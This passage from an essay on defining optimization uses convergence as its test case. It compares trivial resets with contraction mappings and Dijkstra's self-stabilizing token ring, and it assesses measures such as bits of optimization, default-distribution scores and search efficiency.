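The converse theorems also undermine a related proposal, that a system optimizes if there is some quantity that it keeps reducing. Engineers call such a quantity a Lyapunov function and use it to prove that systems are stable. Converse Lyapunov theorems show that, under suitable conditions, a stable system has one. For the processes that Leader describes, the distance from the current state to the fixed point, measured in the metric that makes the process contract, is a Lyapunov function, because each step multiplies it by at most c.

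The quantity can be the absolute value of x for the reset and the halving rule, and the largest error in any state's value for value iteration. The clamp has many fixed points, so no metric makes it a contraction mapping, but it also reduces a quantity, the distance from x to the interval.

If a deterministic process eventually enters its target set and stays there, the number of steps left before it enters falls by one at every step until it reaches 0, whatever the details of the system. This count works for the clamp, and for Flint's robot if the robot always gets the ball to the bottom and then leaves it there. For halving in exact arithmetic, one can count the steps until x comes within some small distance of 0. Daskalakis and colleagues explain that Meyers's method of constructing a metric uses a count of this kind.

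This recipe requires knowing in advance where the process will end up, whereas the square-root program computes the slope of an objective and uses it to choose each step. That difference may be important, but it concerns how the system works inside, so a test based only on whether some quantity decreases as the system runs cannot detect it.

### How hard it is to find the fixed point

The fixed points of many contraction mappings are not easy to find, unlike the fixed point of the reset, which is written in its code. If γ is the gap between the contraction factor and 1, plain iteration needs a number of steps proportional to 1/γ times the logarithm of the accuracy required. This is manageable with a factor of 0.9, but with a factor of 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰, halving the error can take about 780 trillion steps.

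Such factors arise in practice. In Anne Condon's simple stochastic games, two players and chance move a token around a graph. Finding the fixed point of a contraction mapping solves the game, but γ may be exponentially small in the size of the game. *Faster Approximate Fixed Points of ℓ∞-Contractions* (Feodorov and Haslebacher, 2026) points out that plain iteration then takes exponential time in the worst case. A state that hardly moves may also be far from the answer. If one more application of the mapping would move the state by ε, Soleymani and Farina's bounds allow it to be as far as ε/γ from the fixed point.

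Researchers have long had faster, polynomial-time algorithms for ordinary Euclidean distance. For the max norm, which is the natural one for games and value iteration, Chen and colleagues found in 2024 an algorithm that needs to evaluate the mapping only about k² log(1/ε) times, up to a constant, where k is the number of dimensions and ε the accuracy. The algorithm keeps a set of places where the fixed point might be, and each evaluation rules out part of that set. *Query-Efficient Fixpoints of ℓp-Contractions* (2025), which extends the approach to other norms, explains that a contraction mapping f moves any point c closer to the fixed point, so the algorithm can rule out every place that is closer to c than to f(c). If c is central enough, this eliminates a substantial fraction of the remaining places.

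Finding a central point is the hard part. The algorithm by Chen and colleagues makes few evaluations but takes exponential time between them, because it searches for this point by brute force. Feodorov and Haslebacher replaced this search with a faster procedure, then used a theorem that combines solutions to smaller problems into a solution to a larger one. Their running time is subexponential, with an exponent that grows roughly as the square root of the number of dimensions.

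Chen, Li and Yannakakis had proved that theorem by obtaining each central point as a fixed point of an auxiliary mapping. Their later paper, *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (2026), gives a simpler way to find these points. The auxiliary mapping never increases distances, so existing fixed-point algorithms can locate them approximately. Soleymani and Farina reduced the exponent further, to a multiple of the square of log k, which makes the running time quasipolynomial, only slightly worse than polynomial. They describe finding a polynomial-time algorithm for the max norm as a central open problem. *Polynomial-time computation of ℓp-contraction fixed points for even p* (Daskalakis, Farina and Zhang, 2026) gives such an algorithm for a different family of norms, those that add up even powers of the coordinates.

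The problem looks harder still if the metric can be anything. Daskalakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis studied the task of finding an approximate fixed point when the input specifies both the mapping and the metric in which it supposedly contracts. (Two points that show the mapping doesn't contract also count as a solution.) They proved that the task is complete for a class of search problems called CLS, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class. No such algorithm is known. In a CLS problem, a continuous rule keeps lowering a continuous quantity, and the aim is to find a point where the rule no longer lowers it significantly. The proof turns the converse theorem into a practical construction by using this quantity to build a metric in which the rule contracts.

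These results concern the worst case. They show that contraction mappings range from the reset, whose answer is visible in its code, to problems that specialists have studied for decades without finding a fast general method.

### The cost of excluding contraction mappings

If a convergence-based definition of optimization excluded every process that contracts in its usual metric, it would rule out value iteration and gradient descent for ridge regression but still allow the clamp. If it excluded every process that contracts in some topologically equivalent metric, it would rule out almost every continuous process that converges stably to one state, and so almost everything with a single target state. That includes power iteration, at least on starts from which it reaches a single answer.

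The alternative is to drop the condition, but then the reset and the halving rule count as optimization again. To exclude these two and keep the useful methods, a critic needs a property other than contraction, such as how hard the target is to reach or how the system gets there.

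## Resets in networks, where convergence is hard to achieve

How hard a target is to reach depends partly on what each part of the system can observe and change. A processor can overwrite a variable in one step, but a network in which each machine communicates with only a few others may need an elaborate algorithm to do the equivalent. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s, using their own convergence-based definition.

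Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control*, called a system self-stabilizing if it always reaches a legitimate state in a finite number of moves, whatever state it starts in. The designer decides which states are legitimate, and every move from a legitimate state must lead to a legitimate state. Reaching the legitimate states is now called convergence, and staying among them is called closure. Devismes and Johnen (2019), in *Self-Stabilizing Distributed Cooperative Reset*, call a set of states with both properties an attractor.

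The looped reset is self-stabilizing, with 0 as its only legitimate state. The clamp also has convergence and closure if the legitimate states are the numbers from 0 to 10. (Dijkstra also required that some sequence of moves lead from any legitimate state to any other. The clamp doesn't meet this requirement because it never turns 3 into 7.) In exact arithmetic, the halving rule qualifies only if numbers close to 0 are legitimate too. The square-root program doesn't qualify because it crashes when started at 30. Dijkstra's definition therefore includes the reset but excludes Flint's opening example.

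Arora and Gouda (1993), in *Closure and convergence*, gave a more general definition, under which a system has to recover only from the states that a given class of faults can produce. These states correspond to Flint's basin of attraction. The square-root program qualifies if its loop has no exit test and faults change its estimate only to numbers between 0.001 and 15. A thermostat qualifies if the faults are draughts that its heater can make up for, and Flint's robot qualifies if the fault is a moved ball. Damage to the robot's code does not disqualify it, since Devismes and Johnen also exclude faults that alter a machine's code.

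### Dijkstra's token ring

In Dijkstra's example, machines must take turns, for instance to use a shared printer. At any time, exactly one of them should have permission to act. Dijkstra called this permission a privilege, and later authors usually call it a token.

Suppose that four machines, numbered 0 to 3, form a ring. Each stores a whole number from 0 to 3. It can read the number of its left neighbour, which for machine 0 is machine 3, but can change only its own. The rules are:

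```
machine 0:        if left == own:  own = (own + 1) mod 4
machines 1 to 3:  if left != own:  own = left
```

A machine has a token when its condition is true. If several machines have tokens, an imaginary scheduler, which Dijkstra calls a daemon, picks the one that moves next. The ring has to recover no matter which machines the daemon picks. The following run starts with a token at every machine.

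| Machine that moves | Numbers in machines 0, 1, 2, 3 | Machines with a token | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0, 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4 |
| 0 | 1, 2, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 2, 0 | 1, 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 2, 0 | 2, 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

After the fourth move there is one token, and it travels around the ring until something disturbs the numbers. Of the 256 possible states, 40 have exactly one token, and the ring eventually cycles through 16 of them.

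The number of tokens never rises, because a machine that moves loses its token and can give one only to its right neighbour. It never falls to zero either, because if machines 1 to 3 have no token, all four machines store the same number, so machine 0 has a token.

Only one token survives because machine 0 eventually reaches a number that no other machine holds. Machine 0 keeps counting, since the other machines can make at most six moves before it has to move again (one by machine 1, two by machine 2 and three by machine 3). At the start, machines 1 to 3 hold at most three different numbers, so they lack at least one of the four possible numbers. They only copy, so none of them holds the missing number when machine 0 first has it. Machine 0 then cannot move until machine 3 has the same number, which requires machines 1, 2 and 3 to copy it in turn. At that point all four numbers are equal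 and only machine 0 has a token.

This argument works only if each machine can hold as many different numbers as there are machines. If four machines can hold only 0 and 1 and start at 0, 1, 0, 1, there are three tokens. All three survive forever if the daemon keeps picking machines 3, 2, 1 and 0 in that order.

### The same task under central control

A program that can read and write all four numbers needs only one line to repair the ring:

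```
if tokens(x) != 1:  x = [0, 0, 0, 0]
```

Here `tokens(x)` counts the tokens. Setting every number to 0 leaves a single token, at machine 0, and the ring continues from there. Dijkstra notes that such tasks are straightforward when the machines share a common store that records the state of the whole system. Without a common store, he writes, it was an open question for more than a year whether any non-trivial self-stabilizing system could exist. In an earlier manuscript, *Self-stabilization in spite of distributed control* (1973), he recalls spending many months alternately looking for a solution and trying to prove that none existed.

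He did prove that no solution exists in general if the machines are all identical. Suppose that opposite machines in a ring of four start with the same number, and that the daemon picks machine 0, then 2, then 1, then 3, and repeats. Opposite machines are not neighbours, so both machines in each pair read the same numbers from their neighbours and make the same change. After each pair of moves, opposite machines still match, so if one has a token, the other does too. The ring therefore never settles to a single token, which is why machine 0 needs a different rule. The central program doesn't have this problem, even if the four numbers are stored in identical memory cells.

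Dijkstra's ring and the centrally controlled one can start in the same 256 states and end up in the same cycle of 16. From the start and end states alone, we could not tell which program was simple and which took months to discover. So whether convergence is trivial depends on what each part can observe and change, as well as on the input-output pattern. Tixeuil (2009), in *Self-stabilizing Algorithms*, identifies two such limits in distributed systems: each part has only a fraction of the information, and the parts run at different speeds.

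Small changes to these limits can determine whether a system converges. Gouda's *Multiphase Stabilization* describes a ring with the two-valued rule, which is not self-stabilizing in the ordinary sense but recovers if something periodically holds machine 0 back until all the numbers are equal and then releases it. More generally, Gouda, Howell and Rosier (1989), in *System simulation and the sensitivity of self-stabilization*, showed that for many classes of systems, no simulation of one class by another preserves self-stabilization.

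### How a network resets itself

The central program can inspect the whole state and overwrite all of it at once, but usually no machine in a network can do either. Shmuel Katz and Kenneth Perry nevertheless found a general algorithm that converts almost any distributed algorithm into a self-stabilizing version, whenever such a version exists. Their method, like several other general ones, relies on a reset, which returns the network to a predefined correct state after a check detects an error. Devismes and Johnen describe the conversion as inherently inefficient in memory and time, and useful only for showing that it is possible.

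The check can be global, where a leader gathers a snapshot of every machine's state and tests it, or local, where each machine compares its state with its neighbours'. A local check works only if every bad global state produces a mismatch somewhere. For example, the numbers 0, 1, 0, 1 in the two-valued ring give three tokens, but each pair of neighbouring numbers could also appear in a legitimate state. A machine would have to compare its state with both neighbours' at once to notice the problem.

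Once a machine has found a problem, the reset has to reach all the others. The best-known design is that of Arora and Gouda (1994), in *Distributed reset*. The machines first elect a leader and build a spanning tree, a set of links that connects every machine to the leader without forming loops. A review on the blog emptysqua.re describes how a reset then travels through this tree in three waves:

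1. The machine that wants a reset sends a request to its parent in the tree, which passes it on until it reaches the leader at the root.
2. The root resets itself, adds one to its session number and instructs its children to do the same. The instruction continues down to the leaves.
3. The leaves send acknowledgements, which travel back up to the root.

During ordinary work, machines communicate only with others that have the same session number, so a machine that has reset cannot receive outdated data from one that has not. The network then behaves as if all the machines had reset together, even though they reset at different times. Kulkarni and Arora (1998), in *Multitolerance in Distributed Reset*, point out that a truly simultaneous reset would mean freezing the whole network. They therefore require only that the network end up in a state reachable from the intended one.

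They also require that a reset never finish prematurely, while some machine is still in its old state. This is difficult with limited memory, because session numbers eventually repeat. Two machines can then have the same number even though they last took part in different resets. According to Kulkarni and Arora, earlier self-stabilizing resets could all finish prematurely when machines crashed and restarted.

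Faults can also damage parts of the reset itself, such as the tree. Arora and Gouda therefore made the election, the tree and the spreading of the reset each self-stabilizing. Their design still assumes that the machines have distinct identifiers, that the network stays connected, that each machine can tell which of its neighbours are working, and that a machine that stays ready to move will eventually get its turn.

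Devismes and Johnen's algorithm needs neither identifiers nor the assumption about turns. Any machine that finds a mismatch may start a reset, but if a neighbour is already spreading a reset, the machine joins that one instead. Each machine involved records a distance from where the reset began, which prevents overlapping resets from blocking one another. A network of n machines recovers within 3n rounds. A round ends once every machine that was ready to move when the round began has either moved or stopped being ready. With 1,000 machines, recovery may take up to 3,000 rounds, whereas a central program would need a single assignment.

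The algorithm assumes that local checks can detect every bad state. Even when they can, a simple repair may not work, because correcting one mismatch may create another next to it, and so on across the network. Whether this happens depends partly on how the machines are connected. *Self-Stabilization by Tree Correction* (Varghese, Arora and Gouda, 1997) proved that on a tree, any protocol whose errors are locally detectable has an efficient self-stabilizing version.

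### Why the definition keeps its trivial cases

These researchers left the easy cases in the definition. Dijkstra gives a system whose states are all legitimate as an example of a trivial system, and sets it aside. Gouda states as a theorem that every system stabilizes to the set of all its states. In a letter titled *Followup on our last conversation*, Arora (2002) says that stabilization in zero time is "of course possible when all states are legitimate", but more interesting when some are not.

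Flint would exclude this case, as he does the bottle cap, because the target set is no smaller than the basin. But the central program for the ring and the single-variable reset have small target sets, and they also count as self-stabilizing. Researchers in this field make the problem hard by specifying a demanding task and limiting the information available to each machine.

The task specification can rule out some resets. Suppose the central program set all four numbers to 0 on every pass, without checking the tokens first. There would always be exactly one token, but machine 0 would keep it and the other machines would never get a turn. Dijkstra prevents this by requiring each machine to have a token in at least one legitimate state. Gouda similarly points out that a system that resets itself every few hours has to abandon its current state even when nothing is wrong with that state.

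### Applying the precedent to optimization

Limits on observation and action also help explain why some of the test cases look more trivial than others. A program that can obtain only the slope at its current estimate has to approach the minimum step by step, whereas a programmer who already knows the answer can write `x = 1.41421356`. The halving rule is a case of gradient descent on x². It looks trivial to someone who knows the objective, but the same sequence of estimates would be sensible for a program that could obtain only slopes. A thermostat that could set the room's temperature directly would be a reset, and so would a robot that could put the ball at the bottom of the valley without carrying it there.

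However, this explanation depends on how one divides a system into parts. A programmer treats `x = 0` as a single action by a processor with full access to the variable. Physically, the assignment needs many circuits to work together, none of which has access to the whole computer. Flint includes the whole computer in his systems, so he would need a principled way to choose the parts to call the reset trivial on these grounds.

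He also has no equivalent of the designer's specification. A system is self-stabilizing with respect to a task that somebody has set, and one can ask how hard that task is given what each machine can observe. Nobody set a task for a tree, and an observer identifies the tree's target set from how it grows, so there may be no separate task whose difficulty one could assess.

Many people take "optimizing" to imply that a system has a goal, but nobody takes "self-stabilizing" that way, so researchers lose nothing by applying the latter term to a reset. Self-stabilization shows that a convergence-based definition can support decades of useful research while including trivial cases, so including them does not by itself make Flint's definition useless. But this precedent gives no reason to think that "optimization" is the right name for what he defines.

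Requiring that convergence be hard to achieve would not help either. Dijkstra took months to find the rules for his ring, but running them involves no search. Each machine compares two numbers and then copies one of them or adds 1. None of the machines generates alternatives or represents the aim of having a single token. A critic who rejects the reset because it involves no search or pursuit of a goal would have the same reason to reject the ring.

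## Accepting the cases and measuring how much they optimize

One can accept that the reset optimizes and explain why it seems not to, rather than look for a condition that excludes it. Researchers in self-stabilization treat their own trivial systems this way, and it causes them no problems. People who accept the reset as an optimizer usually add that it is a poor example, either because it optimizes only weakly or because it is uninteresting. These claims differ, because a weak optimizer would score low on some measure of how much a system optimizes, while an uninteresting one could score high.

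### Who accepts the cases

Flint accepts weak cases because he thinks optimization comes in degrees. He ranks the ball in a valley low on the scale and the robot that moves the ball above it. *The ground of optimization* places the universe as a whole, which tends towards maximum disorder, near the bottom. Almost all of the universe's possible configurations are already close to maximum disorder, so the target set is nearly as large as the basin, and Flint calls the universe at best an "extremely weak" optimizing system.

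Flint also accepted the black hole, an example from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who credited it to Ramana Kumar. Flint compared it to the rolling ball because it does not respond meaningfully to obstacles, and added that a large planet pulling in smaller ones would also qualify. He later accepted a container built to evaporate any water poured in and condense it at the centre.

Like Flint, Dovetail distinguishes optimization from agency. It describes agents as a special type of optimization process that, unlike a ball rolling into a valley, is "trying" to bring about changes. Its wiki page *Defining optimization* accepts that attractors count as optimization. It suggests that they seem such poor examples because most people are interested in optimization that is unusual, surprising or impressive, and a very simple attractor is none of these. The cases can be uninteresting in this sense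 without being weak optimization.

Accepting simple attractors as optimizing systems can mean accepting more systems than one expects. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, and a lone live cell dies at once. An empty board therefore becomes empty again after someone adds a stray live cell. Researchers who applied Flint's definition to the game at first counted the empty board as an optimizing system. They then realized that any finite pattern would count as well, because the empty space around it also clears away stray cells, and they revised their account because this seemed uninteresting. One reader was happy to accept the result, and proposed treating the pattern and the empty space as two independent optimizing systems for as long as neither affects the other. Accepting the reset similarly means that any computer in which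 a background routine keeps clearing one spare memory cell is an optimizing system, whatever else the computer is doing.

### Bits of optimization

Flint proposed a measure of degree in his exchange with Ngo. Ngo had pointed out that "evolving towards" a target makes sense only if the system reaches the target or there is some way to tell which configurations are closer to it. But once all the configurations are ranked, Ngo argued, sharply separating targets from the rest adds little. He preferred to use a utility function, which assigns each configuration a number, and to require that the system keep increasing it despite perturbations. This would cover someone who wants to travel as fast as possible, a goal with no final state.

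Flint replied that any system's behaviour fits some ranking, so everything would count as optimizing. Ngo gave the example of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If someone moves the rock out of the box, the system does not respond, so it is hard to see what it could be increasing. Flint agreed that only a constant utility function would fit. In his own terms, the rock's basin and target set are the same size, so its degree of optimization is zero. He had no equivalent measure for utility functions and asked whether Ngo knew of one.

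Taking the logarithm of Flint's ratio gives the bits of optimization:

bits = log₂(size of basin / size of target set).

Doubling the basin or halving the target set adds one bit. The rock and the bottle cap both score 0. If 99.9% of the universe's configurations belonged to its target set, the universe would score about 0.0014 bits. These scores match Flint's view that these cases should be excluded or called extremely weak.

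Yudkowsky had proposed a similar formula in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It divides the number of possible outcomes by the number that the agent ranks at least as highly as the one it achieved, then takes the base-2 logarithm. An agent that gets the second best of eight outcomes scores log₂(8/2), or 2 bits. The two formulas give the same score if the agent ranks outcomes only as target or non-target, the possible outcomes are the states in the basin, and the agent reaches the target. They differ for a single random draw that happens to produce the best of eight outcomes. The draw scores 3 bits on Yudkowsky's formula, but it has no basin of attraction, because another draw would probably come out differently.

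The following table applies the bits formula to the test cases and to a program that finds the shortest tour of ten cities. Ten cities have 9!/2 = 181,440 different tours if neither the starting point nor the direction matters.

| System | Size of basin | Size of target set | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset of a 64-bit variable | 2⁶⁴ | 1 | 64 |
| Gradient descent for the square root of two, 64-bit | about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | about 5.6 million | about 35 |
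| Reset of a 32-bit variable | 2³² | 1 | 32 |
| Halving a 32-bit integer, rounding towards 0 | 2³² | 1 | 32 |
| Clamp of a 32-bit integer to 0–10 | 2³² | 11 | about 28.5 |
| Clamp of a 32-bit integer to 0–100 | 2³² | 101 | about 25.3 |
| Shortest tour of ten cities | 181,440 | 1 | about 17.5 |
| Ball in a valley, with or without the robot | 10,000 squares | 1 square | about 13.3 |
| Thermostat | 32 degrees | 1 degree | 5 |

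The sizes for the valley and the thermostat are illustrative. The square-root program's target set contains every value at which its loop exits, so it has millions of members. The table uses numbers a computer can store because, on the entire real line, the reset would have a basin of infinite length and a target of length zero, and the formula would give no finite answer.

The 64-bit reset is at the top of this table, far above gradient descent on a variable of the same width, and the thermostat is at the bottom, so the trivial programs are not weak optimizers by this measure. The reset and the halving rule tie because the formula ignores how a system reaches its target.

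The ball scores the same with the robot as without it, although Flint used this pair as his main example of a difference in degree. One could try to credit the robot by including a barrier in the configuration space. Suppose the valley has 10,000 one-metre squares and a barrier, when present, cuts off half of them from the bottom. With the barrier present or absent, there are 20,000 configurations, two of which have the ball at the bottom. The robot gets the ball there from all 20,000, which gives log₂(20,000/2), or 13.3 bits. The ball alone gets there from 15,000, which gives log₂(15,000/2), or 12.9 bits. The robot's ability to overcome the barrier therefore adds about 0.4 bits. The difference is small because a disturbance that leaves the barrier in place enlarges the target set as well as the basin. Flint's essay measures degree by robustness, whereas his reply to Ngo measures it by relative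 size, which is a different quantity.

### Gleave's argument about larger variables

Gleave's comment gives two versions of one argument. In what he calls the extreme version, he adds dummy dimensions to any system's configuration space and has the dynamics set them all to zero after each time step. He can then make the basin as large as he likes without enlarging the target set, so any system can look like an arbitrarily powerful optimizer. His "less facetious" version is the reset, whose score rises without limit as its variable gets wider.

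Adding k bits that the system never touches multiplies the size of both the basin and the target set by 2ᵏ, so the score stays the same. If the system sets the added bits to zero, only the basin grows, and the score rises by k. A ball in a valley together with a nearby computer that keeps clearing a kilobyte of memory therefore scores 8,192 bits more than the ball alone.

Finding the shortest tour becomes very hard as the number of cities grows, yet a program that finds it needs at least 15 cities to score higher than a 32-bit reset and at least 22 to score higher than a 64-bit one. A loop that clears a gigabyte of memory scores 8 billion bits. A program would have to find the single shortest tour of about 300 million cities to match that score.

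Grading by robustness has the same problem. If each bit of memory counts as a dimension, the 64-bit reset is twice as robust as the 32-bit one, and the gigabyte loop can absorb perturbations along 8 billion dimensions. A robot handling a ball would probably score much lower.

A defender of the measure could answer that clearing more memory is more optimization because it brings more of the world under control. Yudkowsky's essay offers some support for this. He imagines a switch that decides whether the world is saved, and forcing it into the right position requires dumping one bit of entropy elsewhere, for instance as waste heat. By the same principle, clearing 64 unknown bits requires dumping at least 64 bits of entropy, twice the minimum for clearing 32. However, a defender who gives this answer must accept that the reset is a strong optimizer, so anyone who wants to call it weak needs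 a different measure.

Readers had made similar complaints about Yudkowsky's formula long before Gleave. One commented in 2008 that it ignores the number of trials and seems to depend mostly on the size of the problem space. Another compared an optimizer that climbs a single hill with one that finds the highest peak among many hills. If the landscapes are the same size and the peaks are equally rare, the formula gives both optimizers the same score, although the second landscape is much harder to search. Yudkowsky replied that he was only measuring the size of the target, and that how hard a landscape is to search depends on who is searching it.

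### Choosing the configuration space by simplicity

Gleave's first suggestion was to choose the configuration space by Occam's razor, so that nobody could add variables without a reason. This would remove the dummy dimensions, which explain nothing else about the system, but not a real 64-bit variable in a computer's memory. Writing down the width n of an n-bit variable takes about log₂ n bits, so even if we subtracted the length of that description from the score, the 64-bit reset would keep about 58 bits.

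Gleave also expected that observers with different ideas of simplicity would get different scores. He hoped for something like the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. This length depends on the programming language, but by the theorem, changing the language alters it by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string. He suspected that a similar result might not be possible for optimization.

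The reset gives some reason to share his suspicion. If an observer describes an n-bit variable by its value, the reset scores n bits. Another observer might record only whether the variable is zero, which is simpler and still enough to predict what the reset will do. There are then two states, one of which is the target, so the reset scores 1 bit. The two scores differ by n − 1 bits, so no constant can bound the difference as the variable gets wider.

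The defender of weak optimization can't rely on a score of 1 bit, because anyone can describe any system just by whether it is in its target set. Described that way, the square-root program, the tour-finding program and the robot with its ball also score 1 bit.

### Comparing with what would have happened otherwise

Counting states treats them all as equally likely, which is often unrealistic. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with a default probability distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did not act. The score is the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, where p is the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one the agent achieved. A score of 2 bits means this probability was one in four.

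This can give the reset a low score. If the variable would have held 0 nine times in ten anyway, the reset scores log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, whatever the variable's width. The low score is reasonable because the program makes little difference, but it applies only where there is little to correct. If other software keeps filling a 32-bit variable with random data, the same program scores 32 bits again. Flint's definition is about recovery from perturbations, and a variable that someone has just perturbed would not have been 0 without the reset.

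One commenter on the post objected that working out the default distribution "is the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a distribution that reflects this already contains most of what we wanted to measure. The commenter also imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. They are equally easy to press, but on Yudkowsky's measure pressing the first shows vastly more optimization power. Similarly, resetting 64 bits scores higher than resetting 32, although on many processors each takes a single instruction.

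Imagining the default also requires deciding what to remove. One can stop the reset's loop or switch off the thermostat. But Flint denies that a tree has a separate engine of optimization, so there is no obvious part of it to remove. For a ball in a valley, one would have to decide whether to remove the gravity or the slope.

A related approach, which needs no probabilities, is to push the variable slightly, wait, and compare how much of the push remains with how much would have remained with the rule switched off. The halving rule removes half of the push on each pass, which is 1 bit per pass. Near its answer, the square-root program removes about 1.6%, or 0.023 bits per pass. The reset removes the whole push at once, so its score is infinite. The clamp's score is also infinite outside its interval but zero inside it. This approach measures correction well, but it ranks the reset above everything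 else.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* also looks for a measure that uses the sizes of utilities as well as their order. It considers the fraction of the default expected utility, measured from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Suppose that all values of a 32-bit variable x are equally likely by default, and that 0 has a utility of 1 and every other value has a utility of 0. All the expected utility then comes from the target, so the fraction is 1 and the reset scores 0 bits. But a program that finds the shortest tour also scores 0 if every other tour has a utility of 0. And if utility instead rises steadily as x gets closer to 0, the reset scores 31 bits. The post's own objection is that the result also depends on the worst outcome, even if it never happens. In the first example, adding an outcome with a utility of −1 and a probability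 of zero raises the reset's score from 0 to about 31 bits.

A sequel, published three months later, listed conditions that a measure should satisfy. The measure should vary continuously and should not depend on the unit or zero point of the utility scale. It should be zero when an action leaves expected utility at its default level, and higher when expected utility is higher. If an action is a coin toss between two others, its score should be the average of theirs. The sequel proves that any measure meeting all of these conditions is expected utility on a particular choice of scale. In the all-or-nothing case, the natural choice is to measure how much an action raises the probability of hitting the target. Both resets raise it from almost 0 to 1, so widening the variable barely changes the score, but a tour-finding program that always succeeds scores almost exactly the same as the resets.

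The researcher Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the condition about averages. He would first choose a measure of how much an action disturbs the default distribution, regardless of any goal. An action then gets credit only for the smallest disturbance that would have achieved as much expected utility, so any extra disturbance doesn't count. The sequel measures disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a default distribution p and a changed distribution q is the sum of p log₂(p/q) over all outcomes.

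A perfectly reliable reset has an infinite score on this measure, because q gives probability 0 to values that are possible under p. If the reset fails once in a thousand runs, its score is about log₂(1,000), or 10 bits, for a 32-bit or a 64-bit variable. So Garrabrant's measure answers Gleave's complaint about width. However, a program that finds the shortest of ten cities' tours with the same reliability also scores about 10 bits. (If one swaps p and q in the formula, the perfect reset scores 32 or 64 bits, and the complaint returns.)

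Garrabrant's measure therefore gives more weight to reliability than to how small the target is. A researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory took a similar view in comments that a colleague posted under Flint's essay, arguing that any system that gets nearly everything in its basin into the target is a strong optimizer. By that standard, the reset is a strong optimizer, and so is the universe, which Flint had called an extremely weak one.

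### Counting rival systems with the same target

Gleave's last suggestion was to consider how many other optimizing systems have the same target set. If very many systems end up at 0, reaching 0 is no great achievement. He did not say how to count them, and a plain count will not work because infinitely many programs set a variable to 0.

One natural way is to imagine generating a program by tossing a coin for each bit, and to calculate the probability that it robustly reaches the target. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal of that probability. Short programs contribute most to the probability, so the score is roughly the length of the shortest program that robustly reaches the target. For the target 0, that program is something like the reset itself, which is very short. Widening the variable hardly lengthens the program, so the score stays low at any width, and this time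 the low score reflects how easy the task is.

But this success depends on the target being 0. Suppose a reset overwrites x with a fixed 64-bit number chosen by 64 coin tosses. Almost all such numbers have no description much shorter than 64 bits, so the shortest program with this target is at least about that long, and the reset gets a high score. Yet it works exactly as `x = 0` does and seems no less trivial. The gradient descent program, meanwhile, gets a low score because its target, the square root of two, has a short description. Counting rivals measures how complicated the target is, which has little to do with how a system reaches it.

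### Dividing by effort

Yudkowsky distinguished optimization power from intelligence, which he defined as "efficient cross-domain optimization". The word "efficient" suggests dividing the bits of optimization by the resources the system uses. Requiring a system to work in many domains would exclude the reset, but that requirement is separate from efficiency.

On efficiency alone, the reset scores far higher than an exhaustive search. It gets 32 or 64 bits of optimization from one write to memory, while a program that finds the best tour of ten cities by examining all 181,440 gets 17.5 bits, or about a ten-thousandth of a bit per tour. Measuring efficiency per bit of entropy dumped would at least stop the score from growing with the width of the variable, because the reset must dump at least one bit of entropy for each unknown bit it clears. The highest possible score would then be one bit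 of optimization per bit of entropy at any width, but an ideal reset would achieve it.

In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) proposed a measure of search efficiency for living systems, hoping to settle disputes about whether very simple organisms are intelligent. The measure is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of a random walk's cost to the organism's cost. They explain that each point on the scale represents a tenfold reduction in dissipative work (the energy a process loses as heat) compared with the most random search.

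To apply this to programs, one can count attempts instead of energy. Picking random values for a 32-bit variable takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average to hit 0. The reset takes one attempt, so its search efficiency is 9.6. The 64-bit reset has a search efficiency of 19.3. Both figures are the bits of optimization multiplied by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.3). For the square-root program, picking random values from the basin would take about 27 billion attempts, and gradient descent from 1 takes about 1,300 passes, so its search efficiency is 7.3. Exhaustive search for the best tour scores about 0, because random picking takes about as many attempts on average.

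| Measure | 32-bit reset | 64-bit reset | Best of ten cities' tours, by exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits of optimization | 32 | 64 | 17.5 |
| Gain in the probability of hitting the target | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Garrabrant's measure, with one failure in 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Bits per write or per tour examined | 32 | 64 | 0.0001 |
| Search efficiency | 9.6 | 19.3 | 0 |

A measure of efficiency can reasonably penalize exhaustive search, which is a slow way to find anything. But none of these measures ranks the reset below exhaustive search. One might object that search efficiency doesn't apply to a reset, because a reset isn't searching. But that objection excludes the reset by requiring the system to search, not by measuring its efficiency.

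Effort alone, without the division, gives the reset a low score because a single write is about as little work as a program can do. But the halving rule then scores higher than the reset because it takes longer, and a program that counts to a billion before clearing the variable scores higher still. To avoid rewarding wasted time, the measure would have to be the least effort the task requires. As with Dijkstra's ring, that minimum depends on what each part of the system can observe and change.

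### What an observer can predict

*Measuring Optimization Power* also gives a test, separate from its formula, for when it is useful to call something an optimizer. Knowing a system's goal and how powerful it is should let someone describe its future behaviour more briefly. The reset passes this part of the test, because if someone changes a 32-bit variable to a random value twenty times, knowing that it will return to 0 saves 32 bits of description each time.

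Yudkowsky adds the condition that no better description makes talk of optimization unnecessary. If a coin always comes up heads, we can just say so, and saying that the coin wants to come up heads adds nothing. He thinks talk of optimization is useful when we can predict where a system will end up, even after we disturb it, but not the steps it will take to get there.

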